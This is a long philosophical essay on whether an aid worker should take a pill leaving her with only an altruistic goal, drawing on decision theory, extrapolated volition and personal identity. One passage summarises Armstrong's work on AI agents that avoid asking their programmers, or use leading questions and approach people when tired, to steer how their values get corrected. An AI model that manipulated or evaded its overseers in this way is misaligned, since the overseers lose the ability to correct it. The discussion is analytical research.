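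Saying that she cares equally about the world and everything else means nothing until we know how many children's lives equal an evening at home. She could work out the rate from her past choices, but they conflict, since she has given up evenings for trivial paperwork and refused to give them up for epidemics. She could instead pick a rate, but then she mostly decides about the pill by choosing the rate, and the arithmetic adds little.

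Nash's rule avoids this difficulty, because doubling all the A scores doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. But this also means the rule ignores how much is at stake. The friends would reach the same agreement whether each point of A stood for one child or a thousand.

Another common solution is to score the worst life she could have as 0 on each measure and the best as 100. This works tolerably well for R, since there is a limit to how good a marriage and a warm flat can be. It is much harder for A, because the best possible result is unclear, and if there isn't one, the scale has no top. If 100 means that she personally ends all disease, the children she might actually save will barely raise her score.

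If the scale has no upper limit, a high enough A makes the weighted sum favour the pill, however little weight she gives the altruistic goal. With equal weights, the pill wins once A passes 80. If she gave A a weight of only 0.01 and everything else 0.99, the pill would still win once A passed 4,000, so a small weight only raises the score at which she gives up her marriage.

Even a small chance of such a result may be enough. Suppose the pill gives her a 1 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, which would raise her A score to 10,000, and otherwise leaves A at 40 while R falls to 20. Her expected A score is 139.6, so with equal weights she should take the pill. But in 99 cases out of 100 she would lose nearly everything else she wanted and do no more good than before.

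She could avoid this by letting extra lives count for less as the total grows, so that A approaches some limit. If the limit were 80, the full dose could never win. But then the ten-thousandth child she saved would count for less than the first, and that child's parents would find this hard to accept. It is also an odd thing for someone to believe if her altruism consists in thinking that each child matters. (Everitt and colleagues escape the problem by assumption, because their agent's scores have a maximum and later ones count for less.)

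A veto also avoids this problem but goes to the opposite extreme, since her friend could insist on keeping the Sunday card game however many deaths giving it up would prevent. Most people want something in between, where saving a thousand children could outweigh the card game and perhaps the marriage, but a remote chance of saving billions could not take over her whole life. A weighted sum with a limit on A can do this, but she would have to choose the limit, and she would probably do so by first deciding which sacrifices she was willing to make.

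### Whether it is irrational to drop a goal

All these calculations assume that when she decides, she should count goals she won't have afterwards. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan and colleagues distinguish this from choosing ends for good reasons, and argue that someone who abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal she has.

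One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night, and when a friend offers her cake on Tuesday, she declines. They argue that she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Southan agreed that keeping a goal is usually rational and usually makes a person more likely to achieve it. He denied only that giving up a goal is irrational, and he did not predict whether agents would do so.

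A critic in the discussion replied with a simplified version of another example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and the wall will stay unfinished. She knows this and doesn't press it. According to the critic, she is irrational when she decides, because she still wants a blue wall and is passing up something she needs to do to get one. The paper's answer is that she can't have failed at the goal while she still had it. But the critic objected that she neglected the means, and people can do that long before they fail. For example, a student who burns her textbooks in March has already been foolish, even though the exam isn't until June.

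Other commenters thought the paper described an agent that looks only one step ahead, since an agent that planned even two steps ahead would usually keep its goal. Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on how far ahead the agent looks. He was more receptive to a commenter who said that a goal nobody cares about achieving isn't really a goal, and said he was writing another paper on that question.

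Tenenbaum's view, discussed in Andreou (2023), that a person can be irrational over a stretch of time without being irrational at any moment in it suggests a different reply. If he is right, Marian could have gone wrong between the first day and the second even if Southan and colleagues are correct that there is no moment at which she goes wrong.

The critic seems right about Marian if she wants the wall to be blue whether or not she goes on wanting it. But a man who likes olives wants to eat them only as long as he likes them. If he expects to lose the taste next year, his desire to eat olives gives him no reason to prevent that. Ronya's goal may be conditional in the same way.

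Even if Southan and colleagues are right about every goal, their argument doesn't show that the aid worker should take the pill. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't be irrational for her to take a pill that left her wanting only applause. She could also have a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on instrumental rationality. Southan pointed out that a human who abandons a goal may lower her own well-being, which would be a different kind of mistake.

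The difference between Marian and the man with the olives matters more to her decision. She probably wants a warm flat only for as long as she minds the cold, but she wants her husband to have a loving wife even if she stops feeling like being one. In the worked example, she loses 40 points of R by taking the full dose. She can leave out of that loss any points that stand for comforts she wants only for as long as she cares about them. If those come to more than 5 points, the full dose is worth more to her than no pill.

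## Whose approval counts: the person before, the person after, or an idealised version

An aid worker might ignore the loss of some comforts because she would stop wanting them after taking the pill. She would then already be letting her future self influence the decision, and she could go further and let her future self make it. That future self would be glad of the pill if it had made her more useful. But each pill produces a person who approves of it, as Gandhi's pill would, so we can't use her approval to tell a good pill from a terrible one.

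This argument may seem to prove too much, because people often decide what to do by asking what they will be glad of later, and they are often right.

### Being glad afterwards

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman begins *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) with an evening when she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work.

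Harman then describes parents who can give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decline it, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf man whose friendships and character owe a lot to his deafness. They will love him as he is and be glad they declined. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, though she knows this is controversial. Her other main case is a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a child. The girl would love the child and never wish it away, but she should still wait.

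The reasoning in all these cases seems to rely on a principle Harman calls *Reflection for Desires*. It holds that if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and to be in no worse a position to judge then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, so a later self with evidence at least as good is like an expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom a person loves, and that changes. At thirty, the mother has a reason to be glad because of her son, but she lacks that reason at fourteen, before she has him.

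Harman treats future gladness as evidence that can be defeated. It was good evidence about the paper because working was the better choice, and this explained both why she should work and why she would be glad. It is bad evidence if the gladness would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading information, attachment to someone, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

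It would be reasonable enough for the aid worker to be glad later that she took the pill, and the pill wouldn't mislead her about the facts. But she couldn't identify with the woman she would have been if she had refused. She would want nothing for its own sake in the anniversaries she might have spent at home. Harman's closest example is joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. Harman doesn't mind her laziness, and she likes challenging authority. The army would make her tough and respectful, and she would come to value those traits. She thinks that coming to value them is a bad reason to join, although she admits that the mistake is harder to see here than in her other cases.

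If a reliable fortune-teller told the aid worker that in twenty years she would be glad she had taken the pill, she could still infer that it would make her more useful. But she couldn't infer that the extra good was worth her marriage, because her future self would give the marriage no weight.

If she refused the pill, she would probably be glad of that too, as she sat down to dinner with her husband. A case from Harman counts against breaking the tie by asking which gladness would be stronger. Mary has four children and is barely coping, and a fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the fifth child, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will feel only mild satisfaction at having been prudent. She would therefore be gladder about the choice she shouldn't make. The strength of a woman's gladness after taking the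 pill would be no better a guide to whether she should take it.

Harman's account of love may also help someone who refuses the pill. She argues that parents can reasonably prefer their grown-up child as he is, even if things would have been better in every way they should care about had he been different. If attachment can make that preference reasonable, perhaps the aid worker can also reasonably want to go on loving her husband while admitting that the pill would be better for the world. But the parents are looking back on a choice they can no longer change, whereas the aid worker has yet to choose, and children may die if she refuses.

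### A vote for every self

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) thinks that the person before and the person after should both count. He compares a person over time to a company. The present self is the chief executive and has to act on behalf of all the past and future selves as well as itself. Each self scores the life that would result from a choice, and the present self takes a weighted average of the scores.

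To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the aid worker has only a present self and a later one. By her present weights, her life is worth 50 without the pill and 47.5 with it. The woman who has taken the pill counts only how well the altruistic goal is doing, which gives her life a score of 75. If the aid worker refuses, her values stay the same and her later self also says 50. Let α be the weight on the later self. The pill wins when

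(1 − α) × 47.5 + α × 75 > 50,

which is true whenever α is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With equal weights she should take the pill, although she would refuse it if she consulted only her present values.

Pettigrew rejects equal weights because they make it too easy for people to abandon their values. Someone in an oppressive society might be able either to improve it slightly or to train himself to approve of it. Under equal weights, he should choose the training if it would make him approve strongly enough. Pettigrew therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from the person's present ones, at least where those values bear on the choice.

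One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign, but he expects that when he retires he will want the money to go to his children. If he discounted his later self only for being far off in time, a sufficiently intense dislike of the donation could still outweigh his present wishes. Pettigrew proposes giving a later self less weight the further its values are from the present ones, so a more intense dislike makes the later Fernando count for less. The aid worker can use the same rule. A self who has dropped every goal but one has values far from hers, and she should refuse the pill if the weight on that self falls below one-eleventh.

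Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reverses the example. Fernanda wants to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but knows that once she retires she will prefer to give the money to charity. If she favours the self whose values are closest to her present ones, she should commit now to buying the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later self more weight, because that self's values are morally better.

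A defender of the pill will say that the aid worker is like Fernanda. But Fernanda's later self has only become more generous with her money, and as far as we know she hasn't stopped loving anybody. The aid worker has, so it is harder to call her new values better than her old ones. Burri notes that Pettigrew's theory could give extra weight to better values, and she concludes that it offers limited practical guidance. That seems fair, since the person who takes the pill and the person who refuses it could both use his formula and disagree only about α.

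The theory does reveal another problem with relying on gladness. When the later woman is glad she took the pill, she is judging both her life and the one she turned down by her new values. Pettigrew thinks we should instead compare how good the pill life would be for the woman who had taken it with how good the ordinary life would be for the woman who hadn't. He illustrates this with two other pills. One makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, but you get the sorbet. The other makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and you get the ice cream. After taking the first pill you would rather have had the ice cream, but it is obviously still the pill you should choose.

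Suppose that after the pill the aid worker would score her life at only 30, because so many children would still be dying, and would score the life she gave up at 15. She would be glad she had taken the pill, but 30 and 47.5 are both below 50, so no weight on her later self would justify taking it. Whether taking the pill is justified can therefore depend on whether a single-minded altruist rates her life by the children she has saved or by the ones she hasn't.

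### The person she wishes she were

The woman before the pill may be vain or badly informed, and the woman after it is a product of the pill, so it is natural to look for a third judge. Yudkowsky (2004) described one in detail in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his attempt to specify what a superintelligent AI should aim at. He proposed that the AI should carry out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were "more the people we wished we were", so far as their wishes would then agree.

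The simplest part is knowing more. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred has *decided* on box A but his *volition* is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Being more the person one wishes to be is harder. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the murder as a way to protect other people. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

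The aid worker's keynote speech fits this pattern. She says she is giving it because donors will be there, but she mostly wants the applause. She wishes she cared less about applause, and if she did, she would be ashamed of having left the nets to rot. So her extrapolated volition is to go to the warehouse. Yudkowsky says the process should check whether the person wants each desire included, which lets her exclude her love of applause and keep her love for her husband.

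Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, describes people who know themselves perfectly and have "better self-control or self-modification ability". For the aid worker, more self-control would have the same effect as the strengthening pill, whereas with a perfect ability to modify herself she could remove her other goals without a pill. She would still have to decide whether to remove them.

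Yudkowsky also introduced three provisional terms for what can go wrong when somebody extrapolates a volition:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. There may be a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, with no way to narrow it down.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't get it you would complain.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you now. At a short distance you would readily agree. At a medium distance you would need a long education first, after which the result would seem obvious. At a long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

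### Two futures for one status-seeker

Spread is a serious problem for the aid worker. Two extrapolations could begin on the same evening, when she learns that she chose seven of her last ten projects because they would get her noticed. In both, she is ashamed and has as long as she likes to think about it.

In one extrapolation, she asks which of her desires a better person would do without. She gives up the desire for applause at once. She then spends a month on children's wards, hoping to see her priorities clearly. When she comes home to a warm flat, she thinks about how many nets the heating would buy, and stops caring about the flat. By the time she thinks about her marriage, she is used to judging every desire by how much it takes from the children. The marriage takes a great deal from them, so she stops wanting that too and ends up with the pill's single goal.

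In the other, she first asks what harm the seven projects did. She finds that four were as useful as anything else she could have done, so she decides to keep her love of applause but watch it. She also asks why she is so ashamed, and finds it is partly because she wants people to think her selfless. She spends the month with her husband and visits the wards afterwards. The visits move her, and she gives up more of her evenings than before. She ends up caring most about the children, loving her husband, and enjoying applause when it does no harm. She doesn't want to change further.

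The two women know the same facts about malaria and about the seven projects. Their views diverged on the first evening, when one asked what she should get rid of and the other asked what had gone wrong. The order of the visits widened the gap, because the first woman judged her marriage after a month of thinking only about sick children. The single-minded woman thinks the other lost her nerve, and the other thinks the single-minded woman gave up things she should have kept.

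Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't settle which of them to follow. Where a volition has a lot of spread, he wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He also thought a "yes" should lose weight much faster than a "no" as the self giving it gets further from who we are now. If our extrapolated selves, unimaginably different from us, valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we couldn't grasp, that might be a reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not a good reason to fill our lives with them. Because the pill is permanent and leads to one very specific kind of life, by his rule a warning from the second woman should count for more than encouragement from the first.

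This caution makes sense for an AI with power over everyone. It is less convincing for one person deciding about malaria, because some children may die if she waits. The aid worker can also understand the first woman's advice. She understands what it would be like to care only about the children, and it appals her. She is at most a medium distance from agreeing.

The two women do agree about the keynote speech. Neither would have let the nets rot for applause, and their agreement gives the aid worker a better reason to accept the strengthening pill than either woman's view would alone.

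Nobody else may treat the first woman's advice as permission. Yudkowsky warned against going beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolation and too fond of interfering with others for their own good. If she has heard the argument for the pill and still says no, the chemist can't secretly give it to her on behalf of her better self.

### Conflicting goals and coherent preferences

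The commenter under *The curse of identity* who wanted to care only about the world gave another argument for the pill. They said evolution had given them conflicting goals and therefore no coherent volition, so they would rather have a single goal. It is doubtful that conflicting goals rule out a coherent volition, or that lacking one is a reason to prefer a single goal.

In Yudkowsky's document, *coherence* mainly means agreement between the extrapolated wishes of different people. Conflict within one person is closer to muddle, but wanting two conflicting things isn't enough to make someone muddled. If the aid worker misses a speech to save the nets, she can be sorry about the speech and still think she chose well. She would be muddled if she always wished she had made the other choice, whether she gave the speech or went to the warehouse.

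Decision theorists use "coherent" in another sense. They call a person's preferences coherent if she ranks her options without going round in a circle and trades one goal against another at a stable rate, however many goals she has.

The aid worker's preferences might fail this test. Suppose she has offers of three jobs and scores them for usefulness and prestige:

| Job | Usefulness | Prestige | Total with usefulness counted double |
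|---|---|---|---|
| Running the warehouse | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Managing the regional office | 7 | 6 | 20 |
| Being the charity's spokeswoman | 5 | 8 | 18 |

If two jobs differ by three points of usefulness or less, she treats them as about equally useful and picks the more prestigious. Otherwise she picks the more useful. So she prefers the regional office to the warehouse, and being spokeswoman to the regional office. But she prefers the warehouse to being spokeswoman, because those two differ by four points.

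This can cost her money. If she starts with the warehouse job and would pay £100 for each move to a job she prefers, she will pay for the regional office, then for the spokeswoman's job, and then to get back to the warehouse. She ends up in the job she started with, £300 poorer. In that sense her preferences are self-defeating, whatever she thinks matters in life.

She can make her preferences consistent, while still wanting both usefulness and prestige, by fixing how much each counts relative to the other. If a point of usefulness always counts for two points of prestige, she ranks the regional office first, the warehouse second and the spokeswoman's job third, and her preferences no longer form a circle.

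She can also make her preferences coherent by deleting a goal. Without the desire for prestige, she would rank the warehouse first and the spokeswoman's job last. Deleting the desire to be useful would work equally well and reverse the ranking. Coherence therefore gives her no reason to prefer the altruistic goal to the wish for prestige, or either of them to a stable mixture.

The pill might not even remove the aid worker's circular preferences. "Improving the world" covers saving lives, preventing pain and much else. Suppose she compares malaria projects by the number of children they help when the numbers are far apart, and by how certain the results are when the numbers are close. Her preferences could still be circular after she took the pill. She would need to decide how much certainty to give up to help more children, just as she needed to decide how much usefulness to give up for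 prestige.

In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a post labelled low-confidence speculation, DragonGod (2023) doubts that intelligent systems naturally become strongly coherent, though some people expect pressure in that direction. A strongly coherent agent has ultimate goals that never change, and it chooses whatever it expects to do best by a single fixed standard. People and other animals seem to have many values, such as friendship and play, that become prominent in different circumstances, and DragonGod saw little sign that training made AI systems strongly coherent either.

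One commenter thought that agents would tend to resolve the conflicts they noticed among things they cared about, but wouldn't want to become maximisers of a single standard in every part of their lives, because that would go against their existing preferences. This describes the aid worker's second extrapolation well.

Another commenter expected that whichever AI ends up destroying or saving humanity will be strongly coherent, and argued that people could build such a system from existing technology with a clever trick or two. Somebody then asked a question close to the aid worker's offer, which was whether the other person would take a pill that made them maximise one simple goal, "Yes or no please." Someone replied without answering the question, saying that agents with many values could decline to change themselves and still build something else that pursued a single goal.

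That possibility matters for AI, but it also gives the aid worker an alternative. She could set up a charity whose only purpose is to deliver nets, run it by rules that give no weight to who gets the credit, and go home to her husband in the evening. Defenders of strong coherence are right that long and complicated work requires consistent effort, but her work can have a single aim while she still cares about other things.

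### Objections to ideal advisers

The argument against the pill based on spread depends on the idealised women being able to give sensible advice, and philosophers have doubted that too. In an *ideal-adviser theory*, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. To be fully informed, the adviser would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside.

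In 1994 David Sobel argued that no single adviser may be able to know what each possible life is like to live. An Amish farmer's experience may depend partly on never having lived any other way, so someone who remembers living in a city can't fully recapture it. If the adviser tries each life in turn, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she must recover all the memories at the end to compare the lives, and may find that the memories leave her with incompatible standards for judging them.

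The aid worker's adviser would have this trouble even with only two lives to compare. She must stop missing her husband to know what it is like to care only about improving the world, but she must love him to know what the marriage is worth. If she remembers both lives, she may not know which memory to judge by.

Sobel also worried that an adviser who had known much better lives might see her ordinary self as we see someone with severe brain damage, and think that self would be better off dead. Peter Railton's version of the theory partly answers this worry. His adviser has to say what she would want if she were about to become the ordinary person again, which gives her more reason to care how that limited life goes.

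Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that an adviser who could appreciate every life would need capacities that the actual person lacks, and might need to lose traits that make that person who she is. It is then unclear why the actual person should accept the adviser's recommendations. A timid woman might have to become bold to appreciate a bold life, and what she would recommend once bold may not suit her as she is now. An aid worker could raise the same objection to an adviser who had got used to living without love.

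A common reply is that advice can be useful without being perfect. In the LessWrong discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, one participant distinguished theories of what is good for a person from procedures for finding it out. Ideal-adviser theories are usually theories of what is good, so they have to give a plausible answer in every case. Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to be a procedure, and only has to be more reliable than the person's unaided judgment. We trust a doctor who has never had our illness, and the aid worker could likewise trust an adviser who knew her history and had thought for longer.

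This reply works well where sensible advisers would agree, as they probably would about the keynote speech. It doesn't help much with the marriage, where the advisers disagree because of how they came to be. There may also be no precise fact about what is best for her, just as there is no exact number of grains that makes a heap. If so, no improvement in the procedure would produce an answer about the marriage.

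Joe Carlsmith had been sympathetic to the idea that a person's values are what an idealised version of her would value, but in 2021 he doubted that there is one right way to idealise somebody. He imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. This being can't explain why the patterns are good, except to say that they are a bit like happiness, and warns that it would be a terrible mistake to make a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith couldn't say whether the being had seen something precious or had gone wrong.

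He also imagined a novel that contains no false statements and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would think she had seen through her old ideals. For the aid worker, the equivalent would be a saint's memoir that makes readers give up every concern except helping the poor. If the aid worker's idealised self has read everything, it has read both books, and its opinion may depend on which it read first.

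One test is whether the book would have persuaded people whatever it said. If the rhythm of its sentences could persuade people of anything, the book's success would be suspicious. The pill fails this test because the chemist could have made it instil any goal. But Carlsmith notes that people come to love their families and home towns in much the same way, since they would have loved different ones if they had grown up elsewhere. The aid worker can't use this test to dismiss the pill without raising doubts about some of the loves it would take away.

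The aid worker needs a way to choose which idealised version of herself counts. If she relies on her present attitudes, the faults she hoped to correct will influence the correction. She can't rely on her idealised attitudes without first knowing which idealised version to consult. Carlsmith concluded that people can choose how much authority to give their hypothetical selves, and that they must partly create the people they become. On this view, the aid worker can consider both of her imagined futures, but she can't learn from them which one she is obliged to become.

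### Choosing whom to ask

If her present attitudes influence the correction, they may bias it in their own favour. Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studied this problem in AI systems that learn their values while they work. In his example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right.

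Each cake or death is worth one point if the agent ought to produce it and nothing otherwise. If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a cake's is only 0.5. If it asks, it will bake a cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half. A badly designed agent scores both results by its present, undecided values, so it values asking at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. That is less than 1.5, so it prefers not to ask.

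A better agent scores each result by the values it will by then know to be correct. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it can predict that the programmers will say "cake", asking would lead to one cake, worth 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5 because the agent remains undecided until it hears the answer, so it avoids the question and kills three people.

Armstrong's remedy starts from the rule that a rational person who knows what she will believe after seeing the evidence should believe it already. He requires the agent's opinions about which values are correct to follow the same rule, so that it can't expect any of its actions to move those opinions, on average, in a particular direction. He calls this *conservation of expected ethics*. It isn't quite enough, because the agent may be able to predict how its values will depend on some other fact. If it expects to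 hear that the harder option is the right one, it will still want to avoid asking, even if it doesn't know whether the harder option is cake or death. So he also requires the rule to hold conditional on any fact.

Armstrong suggests that an artificial agent might use leading questions, or approach people when they are tired. People manipulate their own moral education in similar ways, by choosing in advance what they will learn. If the aid worker asks a severe grandmother whether she should want anything for herself, she knows the answer will be no. If she asks her sister, she will hear that she should keep her husband. She might put off visiting a children's ward because she knows it would make her give up her evenings, or visit one just before deciding about the pill because she hopes it will have that effect.

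His rule treats values as something an agent can discover, so it is close to the principle that Harman finds plausible for beliefs but rejects for desires. It therefore applies to the aid worker only while she is trying to discover what she values. A month on the wards might teach her something about that, provided she doesn't already know how it will turn out. She knows exactly what the pill will do, and taking it would give her no new information about whether love is worth having. The pill could still be worth taking for the children's sake, but she can't describe it as a way of learning what she really wanted.

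Armstrong also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. It pursues its old goal until the change and its new goal afterwards, and gains nothing by hurrying or blocking the change. The aid worker can't be indifferent, because she has to answer the chemist. But she could have someone else toss a coin to decide whether she spends the first month of her reflection on the wards or at home, and ask a friend with very similar desires to reflect in the opposite order. The comparison would be rough, because the friend isn't exactly like her. Still, if they came to opposite conclusions about their marriages, she would have some reason to suspect that the order had determined their answers.

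## Whether the person who took the pill survives it

A friend who reflects in a different order is obviously another woman, but it is less obvious whether the woman who wakes up after taking the pill is one too. The aid worker's husband might say that he has lost his wife. But if she had stolen a colleague's car before taking the pill, the police would still arrest her, because they would consider her the same person who stole it.

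Her husband and the police could both be right, because they are asking different questions. The police want to know whether she is *numerically* the same individual as the thief, however much she has changed, while her husband wants to know how much is left of the woman he loved. Philosophers ask a similar question: whether enough remains of *what matters in survival*, which is whatever gives people reason to care about their own futures in a special way. A woman in an irreversible coma may still exist, but most of us would see little in her future to look forward to.

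### Same animal, same memories

Whether the person survives the pill is easiest to answer on the biological account of identity, which *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity* (DeGrazia 2005) defends. On this account, each of us is a human organism and exists for as long as that organism is alive. The aid worker's heart and lungs work as well after the pill as before, so she survives. On a related view, she exists for as long as her brain can produce conscious experience, and the pill doesn't affect that capacity either.

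On psychological accounts, survival depends instead on mental links over time. A person remembers what she did last year, carries out what she intended, and keeps many of her beliefs, desires and character traits. *Psychological connectedness* is the number and strength of these direct links between a person at two times. Derek Parfit, who made the notion central to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), suggested that there is enough connectedness for identity if the number of links over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person.

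The aid worker easily passes Parfit's test if we simply count psychological links. Suppose she has 10,000 memories and beliefs and 400 desires, and the pill removes 390 of the desires. More than 96 per cent of the links remain. But this count treats her belief that Lisbon is on the Tagus as equal to her love for her husband. If we weight the links by how much they affect what she does and feels, the percentage falls sharply. Her memories may also be weaker links than they look. She can remember how happy she was on her honeymoon, but the memory no longer makes her want to go back. Even so, she would fail the test only if the lost desires outweighed everything else in her mind combined.

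The bioethicist Walter Glannon thought that gene therapy affecting someone's mental life could alter that person's identity. DeGrazia finds it highly implausible, on any of the main theories of identity, that enhancing a person's mind would create a numerically different individual. DeGrazia's reasons are that the enhanced person remembers life before the treatment and is likely to keep most of her intentions and attitudes. The aid worker loses many intentions that had nothing to do with malaria, so the second reason is weaker in her case. But she does remember her earlier life, and on some psychological theories, to survive she needs to keep only basic capacities, such as the ability to reason, which the pill doesn't affect.

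Hawkins (2019) argues in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change* that people can survive much worse. She uses an example from Bernard Williams in which your captors tell you that they will erase your mind, fill it with somebody else's memories and then torture whoever is left. Williams thought it would make sense to be afraid of the torture. Hawkins agrees, and goes further than he did by concluding that you would still be there to feel it.

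Suppose the chemist told the aid worker that he would break her leg on the morning after she took the pill. She would surely be frightened for herself, and with more reason than the prisoner, because the woman with the broken leg would remember the threat. Philosophers who think that we are essentially persons, with particular psychological histories, reject what Hawkins says about the prisoner, but they could accept that the aid worker's fear is reasonable.

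### The story she tells about herself

A teenager who asks who he is wants to know what he cares about most and what sort of life would suit him. He already knows his numerical identity, meaning which human being he is. He is asking about what DeGrazia calls *narrative identity*, a person's own conception of herself, including her central values, her implicit autobiography, and the people, activities and roles she identifies with. The pill would change nearly all of the aid worker's narrative identity.

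DeGrazia thinks much of the worry about drugs that "create a new person" comes from confusing the two kinds of identity. People argue that such a drug alters a person's identity, and that this is a very serious matter. The drug does alter narrative identity, but altering identity is obviously very serious only in the case of numerical identity, because losing that means ceasing to exist. A person who refuses the pill because "it would be the end of me" may be making the same mistake.

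She could reply that changing her narrative identity is bad enough. DeGrazia asks why it would be bad if she freely agrees to it. One answer is that nobody ought to alter certain core traits, so he considers which traits those might be. He finds no good reason to protect a person's personality, intelligence or need for sleep. He says he doesn't know how to decide about normal ageing. His imagined patients include Chris, who has had years of psychotherapy and wants a drug to make him more confident, and Darian, an academic who wants a better memory and to need two hours' less sleep.

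Neither Chris nor Darian would stop loving anybody. DeGrazia admits that an extreme change of personality might leave people unsure how to relate to the "new" person, but he doesn't expect realistic enhancements to be so drastic. The aid worker's pill is that drastic, so his admission helps to explain her husband's complaint, though it doesn't show that she has wronged herself.

On narrative theories of the self, a person can survive great change as long as a single coherent story covers the time before and after it. The aid worker has such a story. She wanted to fight malaria, other things kept distracting her, and she found a way to stop them. People tell similar stories about emigrating or entering a convent. Oddly, though, she would not care that the story was her own. She might write a memoir to raise money for bed nets, but she would be just as willing to publish somebody else's if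 it would raise more.

### Sharon and Chloe

Even if the aid worker survives, the change may be bad for her. Hawkins calls a change *radical* if it alters several of a person's core values or some deeper feature of her psychology, as the pill does. Hawkins asks why some radical changes are good for the people who undergo them and others are not.

Hawkins judges whether a change is good for someone by comparing how good her possible futures would be for her, regardless of what she wants now. In one example, Sharon is a talented painter who suffers from recurrent depression and has come to see it as something she must endure to have her talent. A drug would end the depression but alter her personality, and she would give up painting. She doesn't want that. But on the drug she would find other work just as fulfilling, get more done and sustain loving relationships, which her depression now prevents.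 Hawkins thinks the drug would be good for her.

Chloe, whose life is going fairly well, hears about a procedure called "the magnificent alteration". It would erase her memories, beliefs and values and give her the personality most likely to lead to a good life. If we judge only by what her future would contain, she should accept. Hawkins, like most people, finds this hard to believe.

Hawkins thinks Chloe would survive the procedure, so she rejects the claim that it is bad for Chloe because she wouldn't. Saying that Chloe would have a new self doesn't help much either, because theories of the self don't specify how much change produces one. On these theories, Sharon might also have a new self, since after a few years on the drug she would care little about most of what used to matter to her, and might even have to admit that she had never been as deep as she thought.

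Hawkins prefers to explain the difference by *transition costs*. Friendships and careers take years to build, so a person who changes radically will spend a long time without either the old ones or new ones, and their later life has to be good enough to make up for that. Sharon has less to lose because she is young and her depression is already damaging her relationships, but somebody with a good life will rarely gain by starting again.

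The aid worker would lose almost nothing in the transition at work, because she would keep her job and her skills. Her loss at home would be permanent, because she would never again want to love a husband for his own sake. Unless her work for children adds a great deal to her own well-being, the pill is probably bad for her even on a theory that gives no weight to her present wishes.

Hawkins concludes that identity matters because of what depends on it: "Some of my prudential goods require that I be me." When the aid worker says she wouldn't survive the pill, she may be thinking of such goods. Her marriage depends on her remaining a woman who loves her husband, and it could end even if she stayed in perfect health.

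### Whether an altruist should mind

But suppose the aid worker doesn't survive. A new woman wakes up in her bed, with her memories, and does more about malaria than the aid worker ever did. The altruistic goal would give the aid worker little reason to object, because she wants fewer children to die, whoever delivers the nets. If she judged by that goal alone, she would regret her own death no more than the death of any other healthy woman her age, and she would weigh the newcomer's life against that loss.

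The chemist could instead offer to kill the aid worker painlessly and replace her with a trained stranger who cares only about improving the world. If the stranger would do as much good as the aid worker would after taking the pill, the aid worker's altruistic goal gives her nearly as much reason to accept one offer as the other, though her husband's grief might differ. Many people attracted to the pill would probably hesitate over this second offer. Either they expect to survive the pill, or they want to be there to see the better world as well as wanting it to exist. The wish to be there is one of the final goals the pill removes, but the person deciding still has it.

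The earlier worked example shows roughly how much survival matters. In it, the full dose cut R, the score for everything she wants besides a better world, from 60 to 20. If she doesn't survive the pill, somebody else will enjoy the comforts that make up the remaining 20, so R falls to zero. With equal weights, the pill life is then worth 37.5 to her instead of 47.5, and she would accept only if the pill raised A, the altruistic score, above 100 rather than 80. If A stayed at 75, she would have to weight the altruistic goal above about 0.63, up from 0.53.

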